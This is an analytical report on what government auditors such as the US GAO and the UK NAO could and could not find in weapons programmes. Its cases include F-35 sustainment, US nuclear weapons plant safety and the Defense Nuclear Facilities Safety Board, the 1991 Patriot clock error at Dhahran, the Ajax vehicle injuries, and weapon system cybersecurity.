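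The NAO traced much of the poor availability to a shortage of engineers. The shortage arose partly because the MoD had assumed that it needed 12 engineers for each aircraft, without allowing for leave, sickness, training or guard duty. An auditor can find an error like this without seeing drawings or secret test results. The MoD approved another 168 posts in 2023 but did not expect to fill them all until 2028.

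The NAO could see much less of the international programme. Its right of access covers documents that the MoD holds or controls, but the main contracts belong to the American government. It cited GAO's published reports for late deliveries and rising support costs, so a partner country's auditor depends partly on how much GAO can see and publish. The MoD had 38 staff inside the Joint Program Office, but they did not formally report on their activities, so the NAO had difficulty assessing how much influence Britain had.

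A vaguer target also made the F-35 harder to audit. In 2018 the MoD defined "full operating capability" for the F-35 as two front-line squadrons of 12 aircraft each. In 2023 it replaced the numbers with a more qualitative test that relied partly on the military judgement of the official in charge. The MoD planned to declare the aircraft fully operational by the end of 2025, although they still lacked a missile that could strike ground targets from a safe distance. The NAO could report that the basis for this judgement was unclear, but it no longer had a fixed standard to show that the judgement was wrong.

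The Public Accounts Committee took up the subject and published its own report, *The UK’s F-35 stealth fighter capability*, in October 2025.

### Fourteen recommendations out of 46

Between 2014 and March 2026, GAO made 46 recommendations on operating and sustaining the F-35. By then the Department of Defense had carried out 14 of them, or 30 percent, although it had agreed with many of the others. The June 2026 audit added three more, and the department indicated in draft comments that it agreed with them.

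This is a poor record for such an expensive programme, and it shows that the department commits itself to very little when it agrees with GAO. The oldest open recommendation, which the department accepted in 2014, is for a technical data plan. Congress kept paying for the aircraft and their upkeep, so officials had little to fear from leaving a recommendation open.

But the ratio is a crude measure of what the audits achieved, because it gives a minor change in paperwork the same weight as a new maintenance strategy. It also combines twelve-year-old recommendations with some made in 2025, which the department could hardly have completed by March 2026. The 32 open recommendations include some on which the department has made progress. GAO noted incremental steps on technical data, for instance.

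Congress has ordered the department to move responsibility for sustainment from the Joint Program Office to the Air Force and the Navy by October 2027. Officials explain some of the delay by saying that most of the seven recommendations GAO made in 2023 depend on decisions about that transfer. That may be true, but four years is a long time to wait when readiness is falling every year.

Audits can also have effects that the count leaves out. The 2025 recovery plan addresses every major sustainment problem that GAO had identified except access to technical data. GAO deserves only part of the credit, because the Joint Program Office reached its diagnosis through its own study, but GAO's reports had described the parts shortage for years and probably made the study's conclusions harder to dismiss. Pratt & Whitney is a clearer example. GAO criticised the support of the F-35's engines in 2021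 and 2022, and the company responded to the problems GAO had raised and has met its sustainment targets since 2022.

The full mission capable rate fell while the department was carrying out the 14 completed recommendations, so their completion does not prove success either. The rate might have fallen further without them, or they may have dealt with matters that had little effect on whether aircraft could fly. GAO's published count does not show which, because it records whether the department did what GAO asked, not whether the aircraft became more ready as a result.

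## What have auditors found in nuclear weapons programmes?

Nuclear weapons are harder to audit than the F-35 because the law restricts technical information about them more tightly. In the United States, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-independent agency inside the Department of Energy, builds and maintains the warheads. The government owns the laboratories and factories, but contractors run them. Los Alamos in New Mexico designs warheads and works with plutonium, Y-12 in Tennessee makes uranium parts, and Pantex in Texas assembles and dismantles warheads.

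The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes most information about the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons secret, as "Restricted Data". An auditor normally needs a Q clearance from the Energy Department to read it, and further approval for the most sensitive details of weapon design. GAO has staff with Q clearances, but few auditors have the training in physics to judge what a weapon designer has written.

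### The department that inspected itself

In private industry, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission oversaw radiation safety and another federal agency oversaw ordinary workplace safety. Neither agency regulated the Energy Department's weapons plants in the 1980s. The contractors and the department that supervised them were each responsible for both production and safety.

Representative Patricia Schroeder asked GAO whether the Nuclear Regulatory Commission should take over safety oversight of the Department of Energy's nuclear facilities. The auditors worked at the department's headquarters and three of its field offices. They read complaint files, accident reports and drill records, and visited several plants, including Rocky Flats in Colorado, which made plutonium parts for warheads. GAO's *Better Oversight Needed For Safety And Health Activities At DOE's Nuclear Facilities* (1981) reported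 serious weaknesses in worker protection, emergency planning, the safety of older buildings and the checking of radiation data. The auditors also acknowledged that the department's records showed few injuries and few radiation doses above its limits.

Many of the older buildings lacked a finished safety analysis, a study in which the contractor identifies what could go wrong and how to prevent it. The Albuquerque office, which supervised most of the warhead plants, had 45 high- or moderate-hazard facilities without an approved analysis. At Savannah River in South Carolina, whose reactors made material for warheads, the contractor had written all its analyses, but the department had not approved about 19 of them. Officials there calculated that the reviews would take 28 years at the current pace. They later assigned more staff and planned less thorough reviews.

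Even a completed safety analysis did not always lead to repairs. A 1975 analysis showed that a plutonium building at the Mound plant in Ohio could not withstand an earthquake or a direct hit by a tornado. Such a hit was unlikely, but it could kill people and do more than $25 million of damage. Safety staff asked for money to strengthen the building every year from 1977, but by 1981 the department had still not funded the work, which would then have cost about $2 million. Auditors can find a failure like this without engineering expertise by comparing the list of hazards with the budget.

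### Who found the hazards?

Others, including workers at Rocky Flats, had found most of the hazards that GAO described in its 1981 report. In June 1980 a Rocky Flats employee noticed a badly fitted filter on a glove box, a sealed box in which workers handle radioactive material through built-in gloves. Staff checked the area three days later and found contamination. The employee complained that his supervisor had delayed to avoid interrupting production. The department never investigated this allegation, but replied 23 days later that it could not substantiate the claim and that safety was the contractor's responsibility.

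Another Rocky Flats complaint, in August 1980, alleged that workers at certain glove boxes routinely breathed contaminated air. The department had the contractor's investigation, which listed at least 14 incidents in that area, but told the complainant that the procedures were adequate and did not mention the incidents. GAO found this by comparing the reply with a document in the department's files.

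Accident investigators supplied other evidence from Hanford, in Washington state, where a plutonium container had burst in 1979 and a container of radioactive scrap had blown apart in October 1980. They said a safety analysis might have prevented the second accident, but nobody had done one. According to the department's own study of its reactors, headquarters had cut its technical staff for nuclear safety from 17 in 1976 to four, two of whom had significant reactor experience.

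GAO found that the department was slow to act on problems it already knew about. Inspectors at Hanford noticed in November 1978 that several alarms for radioactive water were not working. They saw the same fault in January and April 1979, and that November contaminated water leaked out undetected. The contractor did not act until February 1980. The department had also told Congress that it agreed with GAO's 1979 recommendations on emergency planning, but GAO found that most field offices had done little about them. A departmental council had also stopped tracking the recommendations, against the advice of the officials responsible.

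Comparing the complaints and accidents was useful because each one looks like bad luck on its own. But the work depended heavily on workers who complained and investigators who wrote honest reports. GAO would probably have missed a dangerous practice that had led to neither a complaint nor an accident.

### From the first report to a safety board

The 1981 report recommended a stronger safety office inside the department rather than a new safety body. It also suggested that Congress have the Nuclear Regulatory Commission review a number of facilities and report within a year. GAO thought that outside regulation would give the surest increase in independence, but that secrecy and access to the weapons plants made it less desirable at the time. GAO's *Attention to Health and Safety Needed at Pantex* (1991) overstated this early position by saying that GAO had recommended independent, external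 oversight since 1981.

At Schroeder's request, GAO had not asked the department for formal comments on the report, though it discussed the facts with officials. The department therefore objected after publication, complaining that the auditors had misunderstood its approach and that the Commission lacked the necessary expertise (GAO, 1982). *DOE's safety and health oversight program at nuclear facilities could be strengthened* (GAO, 1983) answered the criticism and repeated the call for a reorganisation. In September 1985, four years after the first report, the department created a senior safety office that reported to its Under Secretary, much as GAO had proposed.

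In 1986 GAO no longer considered the new office sufficient and again called for outside reviews of the safety analyses. The Department of Energy replied that the office was independent enough. Fultz (1988), in *Environmental, Safety, and Health Oversight of the Department of Energy's Operations*, told a House subcommittee that GAO had issued more than 25 reports and testimonies on the weapons complex over several years.

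The most alarming of these concerned the Savannah River reactors. In March 1987 GAO told a Senate committee that the reactors might be unable to cool their cores in a severe accident. The contractor already knew this and had reduced the reactors' power in the autumn of 1986. The department reduced it further after the hearing because the National Academy of Sciences, which was reviewing the reactors at its request, considered the first reduction too small. Engineers and scientists identified the danger and judged how much power was safe, while GAO made the danger public. GAO's testimony, *Management and Safety Issues Concerning DOE's Production Reactors at Savannah River, S.C* (1987), also made a more technical criticism, that the contractor's visual inspections of the reactor tanks could not be relied on to find every crack.

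GAO probably influenced the design of a safety board more than the decision to create one. In 1987 it gave the Senate five tests for an effective safety body: independence, technical expertise, the ability to review plants as needed, clear authority to make the department address its findings, and public access to those findings. GAO judged that a Senate bill to create such a board passed all five. The department instead set up its own advisory committee, which GAO concluded failed at least two, independence and authority.

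Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in September 1988. *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Offenhauer 2009), a Library of Congress history written for the Board, attributes this to several pressures. The arms race was fading, so secrecy and the priority given to production were harder to defend. The 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl reactor had alarmed the public, and revelations about the ageing weapons plants were accumulating. Congress argued more about how much power to give a safety body than about whether to have one.

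GAO's reports were among those revelations, and they gave Congress a documented case when it was ready to act. They were clearly not enough on their own, since seven years passed between the first report and the law. Chernobyl and the easing of the Cold War probably mattered more.

GAO's *Ineffective Management and Oversight of DOE's P-Reactor at Savannah River* (1988) reported that the reactor's operators told neither their managers nor the department about a restart problem until the reactor shut itself down. GAO gave this testimony on 30 September 1988, after Congress had finished its work on the Board, so it cannot explain the law, although accounts sometimes connect the two.

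The other event was the raid on Rocky Flats in June 1989, when agents of the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency searched the plant for evidence of environmental crimes. The contractor, Rockwell International, pleaded guilty in 1992. GAO's 1981 report had described the mishandled complaints at Rocky Flats but had also held up the plant as a good example of radiation monitoring. Colorado ran at least 25 air monitors around it and compared its results with the contractor's every month. The report would not have led a reader to expect the raid, but it did not contradict the criminal case, which mainly concerned hazardous waste, a subject GAO had not examined.

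### What the Safety Board can do

The Board has five members, who must be respected experts in nuclear safety. DNFSB's *Board Enabling Legislation* sets out the Board's powers. The Secretary of Energy must give the Board ready access to plants, staff and information, including classified information. It can issue subpoenas, hold hearings and station inspectors at the plants. It cannot close a plant or fine anyone, and its review of a new building may not delay construction. Congress withheld these powers because it feared that a full regulator could hold up weapons production on safety grounds.

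The Board's main instrument is the formal recommendation. The Secretary has 45 days to accept or reject it in writing, and the Board can allow 45 more. If the Secretary rejects it, the Board reaffirms or revises it, and the Secretary must then publish a final decision with reasons and send it to Congress. If the Secretary accepts it, he must send the Board a plan within 90 days and should normally finish the work within a year. A recommendation about an imminent or severe threat goes to the President for a decision.

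According to Offenhauer, the Secretary accepted every formal recommendation in the Board's first two decades and drew up plans to carry each one out. This acceptance rate is not directly comparable with GAO's completion rate on the F-35 (14 of 46 recommendations), because accepting a recommendation takes only a letter. The Board may also have avoided recommendations that it expected the Secretary to reject. The deadlines and the Board's specialists probably still helped. GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1994) credited the Board and the department's own reforms with improving safety.

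Congress at first left Pantex, where workers handle complete warheads, outside the Board's remit. In 1991, GAO found that Pantex had the same kinds of safety problems as the other plants and one of the highest injury rates in the complex. It argued that Pantex also needed outside oversight. Congress later extended the remit to Pantex, and the Board now keeps inspectors there.

The law did not remove the conflict of interest that GAO described in 1981. The Board advises the Secretary of Energy, and *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Sosson, 2026), a presentation by an Energy Department official, quotes the Atomic Energy Act's description of the Secretary as "operator and regulator" of the plants.

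### A board with one member

The Board needs three members for a quorum and has not had all five since 2017. It lost its quorum in January 2025, for the second time in its history. Acting Chairman Thomas Summers left on 18 October 2025, when his second term ended. By December, Patricia Lee was the only member left, according to *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty, 2025).

A reform was part of the cause. In 2018 outside reviewers found the Board's members so divided that staff had lost confidence in them, and recommended new appointments. The original law let a member stay until a successor arrived. Congress ended this in the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2020, except when keeping a member would preserve a quorum. The change made it easier to remove quarrelsome members, but the President and the Senate did not fill seats as quickly as they emptied. The two members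 serving in mid-2025 had each waited more than a year between nomination and confirmation. A term also starts when the previous one expires, even if the seat is empty, so the newest member had lost nearly two years of hers before she was sworn in.

GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), published in September, explains that after a year without a quorum, the Board would be able to offer the department little more than non-binding advice. It would lose the power to issue recommendations, which do not bind the Secretary to act but do require him to respond publicly. The Spokesman-Review reported in October 2025 that the Board would lose this power by January 2026 unless it gained members.

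The Board's staff of about 110, most of them technical, could keep inspecting plants and writing reports. Before leaving, Summers delegated limited powers to senior officials, including the power to require reports from the department, the Exchange Monitor reported. Energy Department officials told GAO that the vacancies did not affect their daily dealings with the Board. This is plausible for routine matters, but the missing powers would matter when the department disagreed with the inspectors, who could no longer force the Secretary to explain himself.

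GAO's only new recommendation was that the Board improve its staffing plan by naming who should do what and by when. This is sensible, but the Board's vacant seats are a bigger problem. GAO was auditing the Board's management, and the Board cannot appoint its own members, so GAO could only suggest that the Board's leaders tell the White House and Congress about their concerns.

### A lost recipe and an unfinished plan

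Two later GAO audits examined whether the weapons complex could still make what it had promised. The first, in March 2009, covered the refurbishment of the W76, a warhead carried by submarine-launched Trident missiles. The warhead contains a secret material codenamed Fogbank. GAO reported that NNSA had lost the knowledge of how to make Fogbank because it had kept few records of the 1980s process and almost all the experienced staff had retired or left.

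NNSA had recognised this risk in 2000 and planned to build a new production plant early, practise in a small pilot plant in the meantime, and consider a substitute material. GAO found that it had not carried out these steps effectively, so little time remained when production problems arose. These problems delayed the refurbishment by about a year and cost nearly $70 million.

The auditors could establish all this from plans, budgets and staff records, but not why the new Fogbank was faulty. Engineers later worked out that the original process had depended on an impurity in one of the ingredients, which the modern process removed. The workers of the 1980s had not known that the impurity mattered, so even perfect records of their instructions might not have contained the answer.

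The second audit concerned plutonium pits, the hollow cores that start a warhead's nuclear explosion. Rocky Flats made them until 1989, and the United States has not produced them in large numbers since. Congress required NNSA to be able to make at least 80 a year by 2030, and NNSA chose to split the work between Los Alamos and a new plant at Savannah River. In January 2023 GAO reported that NNSA had neither a comprehensive schedule nor a complete cost estimate for the effort. The potential costs GAO could identify added up to at least $18 billion to $24 billion.

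Without a complete schedule, NNSA cannot tell which delay will hold up the rest of the work, because each plant needs equipment, trained workers and safety approvals in a certain order. Congress likewise cannot know what it is committing itself to when it pays for one building at a time.

The Safety Board also examined the new Savannah River plant. The designers had assumed that workers would see or smell a spill or fire and leave before they received any radiation. The Board pointed out that the department's other plutonium plants did not rely on this assumption, and asked the department for a written report. GAO's audit could have been correct about the cost and schedule without addressing this problem. Finding it took people who knew how plutonium plants work and had read the design.

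### Britain's warhead plants

British auditors now publish far more about nuclear weapons than they did when the cost of Chevaline was secret, though they write mainly about money and management. The National Audit Office's *The Defence Nuclear Enterprise* (2018) reviewed the submarines, reactors, missiles and warheads together. The Ministry of Defence expected to spend £50.9 billion on nuclear equipment and support over ten years, £2.9 billion more than its budget. Four main contractors held 97 percent of the nuclear contracts by value, and the navy was short of 337 skilled nuclear staff.

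The gap was about 6 percent of planned spending, modest for such a programme. But nuclear work took about a quarter of the MoD's equipment budget, so an overrun could force cuts elsewhere. The NAO intended the review to help Parliament understand the programme, and did not judge the programme's value for money.

Two years later the NAO did judge how the MoD was managing three building projects. The figures in the table come from the NAO's *Managing infrastructure projects on nuclear-regulated sites* (2020).

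| Project | First cost estimate | Estimate in late 2019 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| MENSA, for assembling and dismantling warheads at Burghfield | £734 million | £1,806 million | 6.3 years |
| Reactor core factory at Derby | £328 million | £474 million, without building the second phase | 5.1 years |
| Submarine assembly buildings at Barrow | £111 million | £240 million | 1.7 years |

Together the projects were £1.35 billion over their first estimates. The NAO attributed £647 million of this, almost half, to the MoD's decision to start building before it had settled what it needed. The first reactor core building, for example, turned out to be too small. The contracts also did little to discourage delay. Work was put off partly because the MoD needed to save money that year, and the Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), which makes and maintains Britain's warheads, earned additional fees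 as a result. The MoD had made similar mistakes in the 1980s and 1990s, and the NAO found no example of it formally recording and sharing the lessons.

The regulatory arrangements contributed too. The Office for Nuclear Regulation, which is independent of the MoD, enforces safety at licensed sites such as Burghfield. The site's operator designs buildings to satisfy the regulator, and the MoD pays for them. Neither the operator nor the regulator has a formal duty to seek value for money, so a designer may specify thicker walls than the rules require. The NAO saw signs that this had happened, but said that measuring the excess would take an in-depth technical review comparing the designs with the requirements.

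This is almost the reverse of the American problem in 1981, when one department weighed safety against production and often put off safety work. Britain's outside regulator protects safety better, at some risk of waste, which seems preferable to neglecting safety when handling warheads. But delays also create safety problems. Because MENSA was late, AWE had to keep using the old warhead building, and the MoD expected to spend £21 million on upgrades to keep the regulator's approval.

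The Comptroller and Auditor General qualified his opinion on the MoD's 2024–25 accounts because of AWE as well as the unauthorised spending. Allison reported in the UK Defence Journal that the accounts valued AWE's unfinished projects at £6.13 billion, and that the MoD could not supply adequate evidence for much of that figure. About £1.5 billion of it was for "legacy projects" whose value had not changed for several years.

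This does not mean that £6.13 billion is missing. A department may count spending on an unfinished building as an asset if it still expects to use the building, but should write the cost off if it has abandoned the project. The MoD could not show which treatment was right for the legacy projects, and other balances also appeared to break accounting rules. The MoD and AWE have begun a review, which the NAO planned to examine in its audit of the 2025–26 accounts.

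### Could these audits judge a warhead's safety?

None of these audits tested whether a warhead is safe, meaning that it would not produce a nuclear explosion if it were dropped, burned or involved in an aircraft crash. GAO examined the plants, budgets and management, and the NAO left safety to the regulators. In the United States, the directors of the weapons laboratories assess the safety and reliability of each type of warhead every year. They know the subject best, but their laboratories also designed the weapons.

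Congress excluded "functions relating to the safety of atomic weapons" from the Safety Board's remit in its founding law, although the Board may see information about weapons when it needs it for its other work. The Board can ask whether a procedure at Pantex might endanger the people dismantling a warhead, but it cannot review the safety of the warhead's design.

GAO has no such exclusion. With the right clearances, it could check whether the laboratories had carried out the tests they planned, whether a known fault had gone unrepaired for years for lack of money, and whether anyone had overruled a worried engineer. The Mound and Rocky Flats cases show that auditors can do this kind of checking well. But if two groups of physicists disagreed about what a fire would do to a warhead, GAO would have to hire its own experts or report that it could not resolve the disagreement.

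The explosion at Hanford in August 1976 shows how easily a check of the paperwork could mislead. The blast contaminated five workers, one of whom received the largest dose of alpha radiation anyone was known to have survived. An auditor who checked beforehand would have found that the contractor had completed a safety analysis, but the analysis did not cover the process as the workers ran it and overlooked safety information already in the scientific literature.

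## Have auditors caught dangerous faults in other weapons before they did harm?

The audits of nuclear plants relied heavily on hazards that workers, inspectors and accident investigators had already written down. Three audits of other weapons also relied on dangers that somebody else had found first. GAO examined the Patriot missile system after a software fault let through a missile that killed 28 soldiers. The NAO examined the Ajax armoured vehicle during its development, after it had harmed some of the crews testing it. GAO also studied the computer security of new American weapons before the faults had done any known harm.

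### The Patriot at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks near Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, killing 28 soldiers and wounding 97 other people. A Patriot battery stationed there to shoot down such missiles did not fire.

GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) explains how a Patriot battery could lose a missile it had already detected. When the radar detected something that looked like a Scud, the computer used the object's speed and the time of the detection to predict where it would be next. The radar then processed signals only from a small area around that position, called the range gate. If the object appeared there, the computer classified it as a Scud and the battery could fire. If the gate was in the wrong place, the battery lost the missile.

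The prediction needed an accurate clock. The Patriot's computer counted time in whole tenths of a second and multiplied the count by one tenth to get seconds. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form. In binary it is 0.000110011001100..., with 1100 repeating forever. The computer, a 1970s design, stored numbers in only 24 bits, so it cut off the remaining digits. GAO's figures fit a stored value of 838,860 ÷ 8,388,608, which is about 0.0999999046 instead of 0.1.

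The computer therefore lost about 0.000000095 seconds with every tick. Over 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, the error grew to about 0.34 seconds. A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time.

The table gives GAO's figures for the clock error and the shift in metres. The last column is extrapolated from an Israeli measurement of a 20 percent shift after eight hours, with the shift growing in proportion to time.

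| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) | Shift as a share of the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 2.5% |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50% |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 120% |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 | 180% |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250% |

The shift is the clock error multiplied by the missile's speed. GAO did not state the speed it used for the table, but a shift of 687 metres in 0.3433 seconds implies about 2,000 metres per second, or nearly 4,500 miles per hour. Elsewhere in the report GAO put a Scud's speed at about 3,750 miles per hour, which would make the shift after 100 hours about 575 metres. The difference does not affect the conclusion, because Army officials told GAO that the Patriot could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50 percent, and the battery at Dhahran had passed that point days earlier.

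The Israeli army supplied the first evidence of the fault. American commanders had decided not to attach data recorders to their Patriots because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. Israeli commanders used the recorders, and the US Army office that maintained the Patriot's software received their data on 11 February. The office released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February it warned Patriot users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but did not say how long was too long.

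The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), which drew on Army documents, reported that it arrived in Saudi Arabia on 24 February. Both dates may be right, since GAO attributed the delay partly to the difficulty of arranging wartime ground transport.

No audit could have prevented the deaths in the time available. The attack came 14 days after the Israeli data arrived, and GAO's protocols now allow an agency that long to arrange the first meeting.

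GAO did not discover the cause either. Army investigators had already blamed the computer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*, and the Army announced its results in mid-June 1991, the month GAO began work. But GAO's team, which included a computer scientist, did its own analysis of the tracking programs, checked some of the individual machine instructions and recalculated the correction. The auditors also intercepted Scuds in a simulation.

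GAO's most useful finding was that Army officials had the Israeli figure but did not use it to work out when the Patriot would stop tracking Scuds. If the gate shifts by 20 percent in eight hours, it shifts by 50 percent in 20, which is enough to lose the target. The officials told GAO they had assumed that nobody would run a battery for so long. This was reasonable for Europe, where the Army had designed the Patriot to move often and operate for a few hours at a time, but much less so in Saudi Arabia, where batteries stayed in fixed positions. A warning to restart the computer well before 20 hours would have been enough, because a restart took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero.

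GAO's account of the fault is good but incomplete. If the computer had converted two clock readings with the same error, most of that error should have cancelled when it subtracted one reading from the other, and GAO did not explain why it did not cancel.

The Army had corrected the software before the audit began and later ran an endurance test to check for other problems during long use. GAO made no recommendations. Its later, broader report, *Software Challenges in Mission-Critical DOD Systems*, found that the Department of Defense's software testing methods were often flawed. Some programmes had tested against inaccurate models, and others had not tested the complete system together.

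### Ajax

Ajax is a family of six types of armoured vehicle that General Dynamics builds for the British Army. In 2014 the MoD ordered 589 of them under a £5.5 billion contract and expected the first usable ones in 2020. All such vehicles are noisy and shake, but the trial vehicles exceeded the legal limits for noise and vibration and may have damaged some soldiers' hearing.

The National Audit Office's *The Ajax programme* (2022) traced how the warnings moved through the MoD. The table lists the main steps.

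| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| From 2014 | Scientists at the MoD's research laboratory, Dstl, warn its equipment branch that Ajax may not comply with the law |
| Late 2019 | The Army's trials team raises concerns about vibration |
| July 2020 | The trials team begins to report injuries |
| August 2020 | The Army and the equipment branch accept documents declaring the vehicles safe for training, with some limits |
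| September 2020 | The official in charge of the programme learns of the excessive noise and vibration |
| November 2020 | Briefings for the procurement minister first mention the problem |
| March 2021 | The programme's quarterly reports first mention it |
| December 2021 | The MoD publishes its own safety review |
| March 2022 | The NAO publishes its report |

The NAO thus reported at least seven years after the first warning and 20 months after the first reported injuries. The main facts about the injuries were already public. In December 2021 the procurement minister, Jeremy Quin, told the House of Commons in his *Defence Ministerial oral statement on the AJAX programme* that 17 people were still under specialist care for their hearing. Doctors had recommended long-term limits on noise exposure for 11, seven of whom already had hearing problems before working on Ajax. Quin said that the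 vehicle might have contributed to hearing loss in a small number of people but that the MoD could not yet prove it. The MoD's review found that the Army tacitly expected soldiers to endure such conditions.

The National Audit Office also explained why the warnings had so little effect. Dstl only advised the programme, so it could not make anyone deal with its concerns. The MoD focused on when Ajax would enter service, and it paid General Dynamics for reaching production milestones. The company built vehicles while it was still designing them, and the two stages overlapped by almost eight years instead of the expected three years and four months. Solving a design problem could therefore mean altering finished vehicles.

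The NAO also reported that Dstl was tracking 136 concerns about Ajax, only four of which related to noise and vibration. General Dynamics said it had not known about Dstl's concerns while it was designing the vehicles. The MoD had imposed 27 restrictions on the vehicles' use, 22 of them for safety.

But the NAO could not establish whether Ajax was safe. General Dynamics said it was safe if crews wore suitable hearing protection, and blamed some of the noise on the Army's headsets. The MoD disagreed, but its trials had measured the noise and vibration without identifying the cause, so the NAO had no test result to settle the dispute. It set out both positions and wrote that it was not yet clear whether the problems could be solved.

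The NAO could have examined the programme earlier, since the Comptroller and Auditor General can choose his own subjects. Auditors who read the programme's files in 2017, for example, would probably have found Dstl's warnings. They might still have missed how important the warnings were, because a possible breach of noise limits does not stand out among dozens of technical concerns about a vehicle that nobody has driven much.

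Four days after the report was published, a Member of Parliament used it to ask why the quarterly reports had left out noise and vibration for so long. Quin replied in *Ajax Vehicles* (2022) that it was normal for a programme to be overcoming such technical challenges at that stage. In June the Public Accounts Committee told the MoD to "fix or fail this programme", as Overt Defense's *UK Public Accounts Committee Head* (2022) reported. The MoD chose to fix it. It had already appointed a full-time head for the programme, and after a 2023 review by the barrister Clive Sheldon it let Dstl take unresolved concerns to the MoD's chief scientific adviser, according to Civil Service World's *MoD creates more routes for officials to raise safety concerns following review*.

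### The second set of injuries

These changes did not stop it from happening again. On 5 November 2025 the defence minister Luke Pollard declared that Ajax had reached initial operating capability, the minimum level at which the Army can usefully deploy it. The day before, he had asked senior officers and officials for reassurance about its safety. They told him it was "demonstrably safe", according to the UK Defence Journal's *Ajax programme boss sacked after safety failures*.

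Later that month soldiers used Ajax in Titan Storm, an exercise on Salisbury Plain. The Army stopped the exercise after eight days because 35 soldiers had reported symptoms of noise and vibration injuries. Some vomited or shook uncontrollably after leaving the vehicles, sources told The Times. Later accounts usually put the number at 33 because, as Portal Obronny's *Ajax nie był bezpieczny?* explains, doctors found that two soldiers' symptoms had nothing to do with Ajax.

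Pollard suspended all training with the vehicle, and in December he also halted trials. In January 2026 he removed the head of the programme and withdrew the declaration of operating capability, but allowed testing to resume. Markson (2026) reports in *‘Angry is an understatement’* that a ministerial review found safety issues "were not elevated to an appropriate level".

In April Pollard (2026) told Parliament that the Army's safety investigators had found no single cause. The factors they identified include incorrect track tension, loose or missing bolts on the engine deck, and exposure to cold, according to The Week's *Why ‘troubled’ Ajax tanks are making a comeback*. The MoD had told the Public Accounts Committee in March that Ajax was safe when soldiers operated and maintained it correctly. The committee considered this unrealistic, according to NEN's *Dither and Delay*. The committee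 is right, because crews will find it harder to check bolts and track tension in a war than in training.

Jonathan Simcock, a former head of the government's projects authority, published a further review on 30 November 2026. He concluded that the vehicles had been "well short" of the quality needed for real operations when Pollard made his declaration (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *UK MoD to spend another £2.2 billion to fix Ajax*). Simcock also found that leaders had often disregarded staff's concerns, and that many of the shortcomings were ones Sheldon had described in 2023, although all the leaders had since changed. He found no evidence that leaders had knowingly hidden safety concerns from ministers (Fox and Lion, 2026, *UK adds £2.2bn to Ajax budget after safety review*).

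The MoD announced another £2.2 billion for Ajax on the same day, taking the total above £8 billion. Pollard said that most of the new money would pay for maintenance and support that the MoD had always planned, although news outlets described it in their headlines as the price of fixing the vehicle. Limited training has resumed.

In 2022, more than three years before Titan Storm, the NAO warned of the most important weakness, which was that programme risks and trial results did not reach senior people in time. The ministerial review of 2026 described much the same failure. The audit was accurate, but it did not protect the soldiers. The MoD had changed the programme's leaders and procedures, but the people who knew about the risks still did not make the minister understand them.

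### The security of new weapons

Modern weapons depend on software to aim missiles, fly aircraft and supply pilots with oxygen, so an attacker who gets into the software could disable a weapon or endanger its crew. At the request of the Senate Armed Services Committee, GAO examined how well the Department of Defense protected weapons in development against such attacks in *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (GAO, 2018), published that October.

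GAO's auditors read the department's reports on selected weapons that its own testers, not GAO, had tried to break into between 2012 and 2017. They also interviewed the military test organisations, the NSA and officials from nine weapons programmes. *GAO Vulnerabilities Plague Entire Generation of U.S. Weapons Systems* (OODA Loop, 2018) quotes GAO's statement that the testers routinely found "mission-critical" vulnerabilities in nearly all the systems under development. Many of the causes were basic, such as badly managed passwords and unencrypted communications.

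Programme officials told GAO that their weapons were secure and dismissed some test results as unrealistic. That criticism may sometimes have been fair, because a tester can start with access that an enemy would struggle to get. But the testers often succeeded with fairly simple tools and went largely undetected. A foreign intelligence service would have more time and better tools, so the tests could just as easily have understated the danger.

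"Nearly all" applies only to the weapons whose test reports GAO read. GAO chose the reports, and its nine programmes were not a representative sample. Some faults may also have disappeared before the weapons entered service. One weapon kept out remote attackers, though not insiders, according to an article by Lygaas. But the department had not tested every programme, and its tests did not cover the full range of threats. GAO concluded that the known vulnerabilities were probably a fraction of the total.

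The auditors' main contribution was to compare test reports across programmes. A programme office that reads only its own results can treat a weak password as a local mistake. GAO's comparison made it hard to deny that the problem was department-wide, and GAO concluded that the department probably had "an entire generation" of weapons designed without enough attention to security.

GAO did not publicly name the weapons that had failed or their programmes. It illustrated its points with fictitious ones and planned a classified briefing for Congress. This secrecy was justified, because a list of weak weapons would help an attacker. GAO also made no recommendations, which is harder to defend. It explained that this was its first report on the subject and that it would continue its work, but without recommendations the department did not have to reply and GAO had nothing to follow up.

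The department had begun to revise its policies in 2014, before the audit. GAO returned to the subject in 2021 and found that the department had better access to expertise and was testing more. But some programmes had still signed contracts that did not state what security the weapon needed. A contractor has little reason to provide protection that its contract does not mention, and the government may have to pay extra to add it later. GAO recommended that the Army, the Navy and the Marine Corps give their programmes clearer guidance on writing these requirements.

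### Auditors and other people's tests

These cases suggest that auditors find safety faults mainly where someone else has tested the equipment and recorded the result. GAO had the Israeli recordings and the Army's investigation when it examined the Patriot. It had the Pentagon's test reports when it examined the security of new weapons. The NAO had Dstl's warnings and the trials team's injury reports. Three cases cannot prove a general rule, especially since auditors tend to choose programmes already in trouble.

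The Patriot audit comes closest of the three to a counterexample, because GAO's staff read the software themselves. But the Army had told them where to look, and confirming a known error is far easier than finding an unknown one. GAO's criticism of the reactor inspections at Savannah River was also technical, but GAO did not find any cracks that the inspectors had missed.

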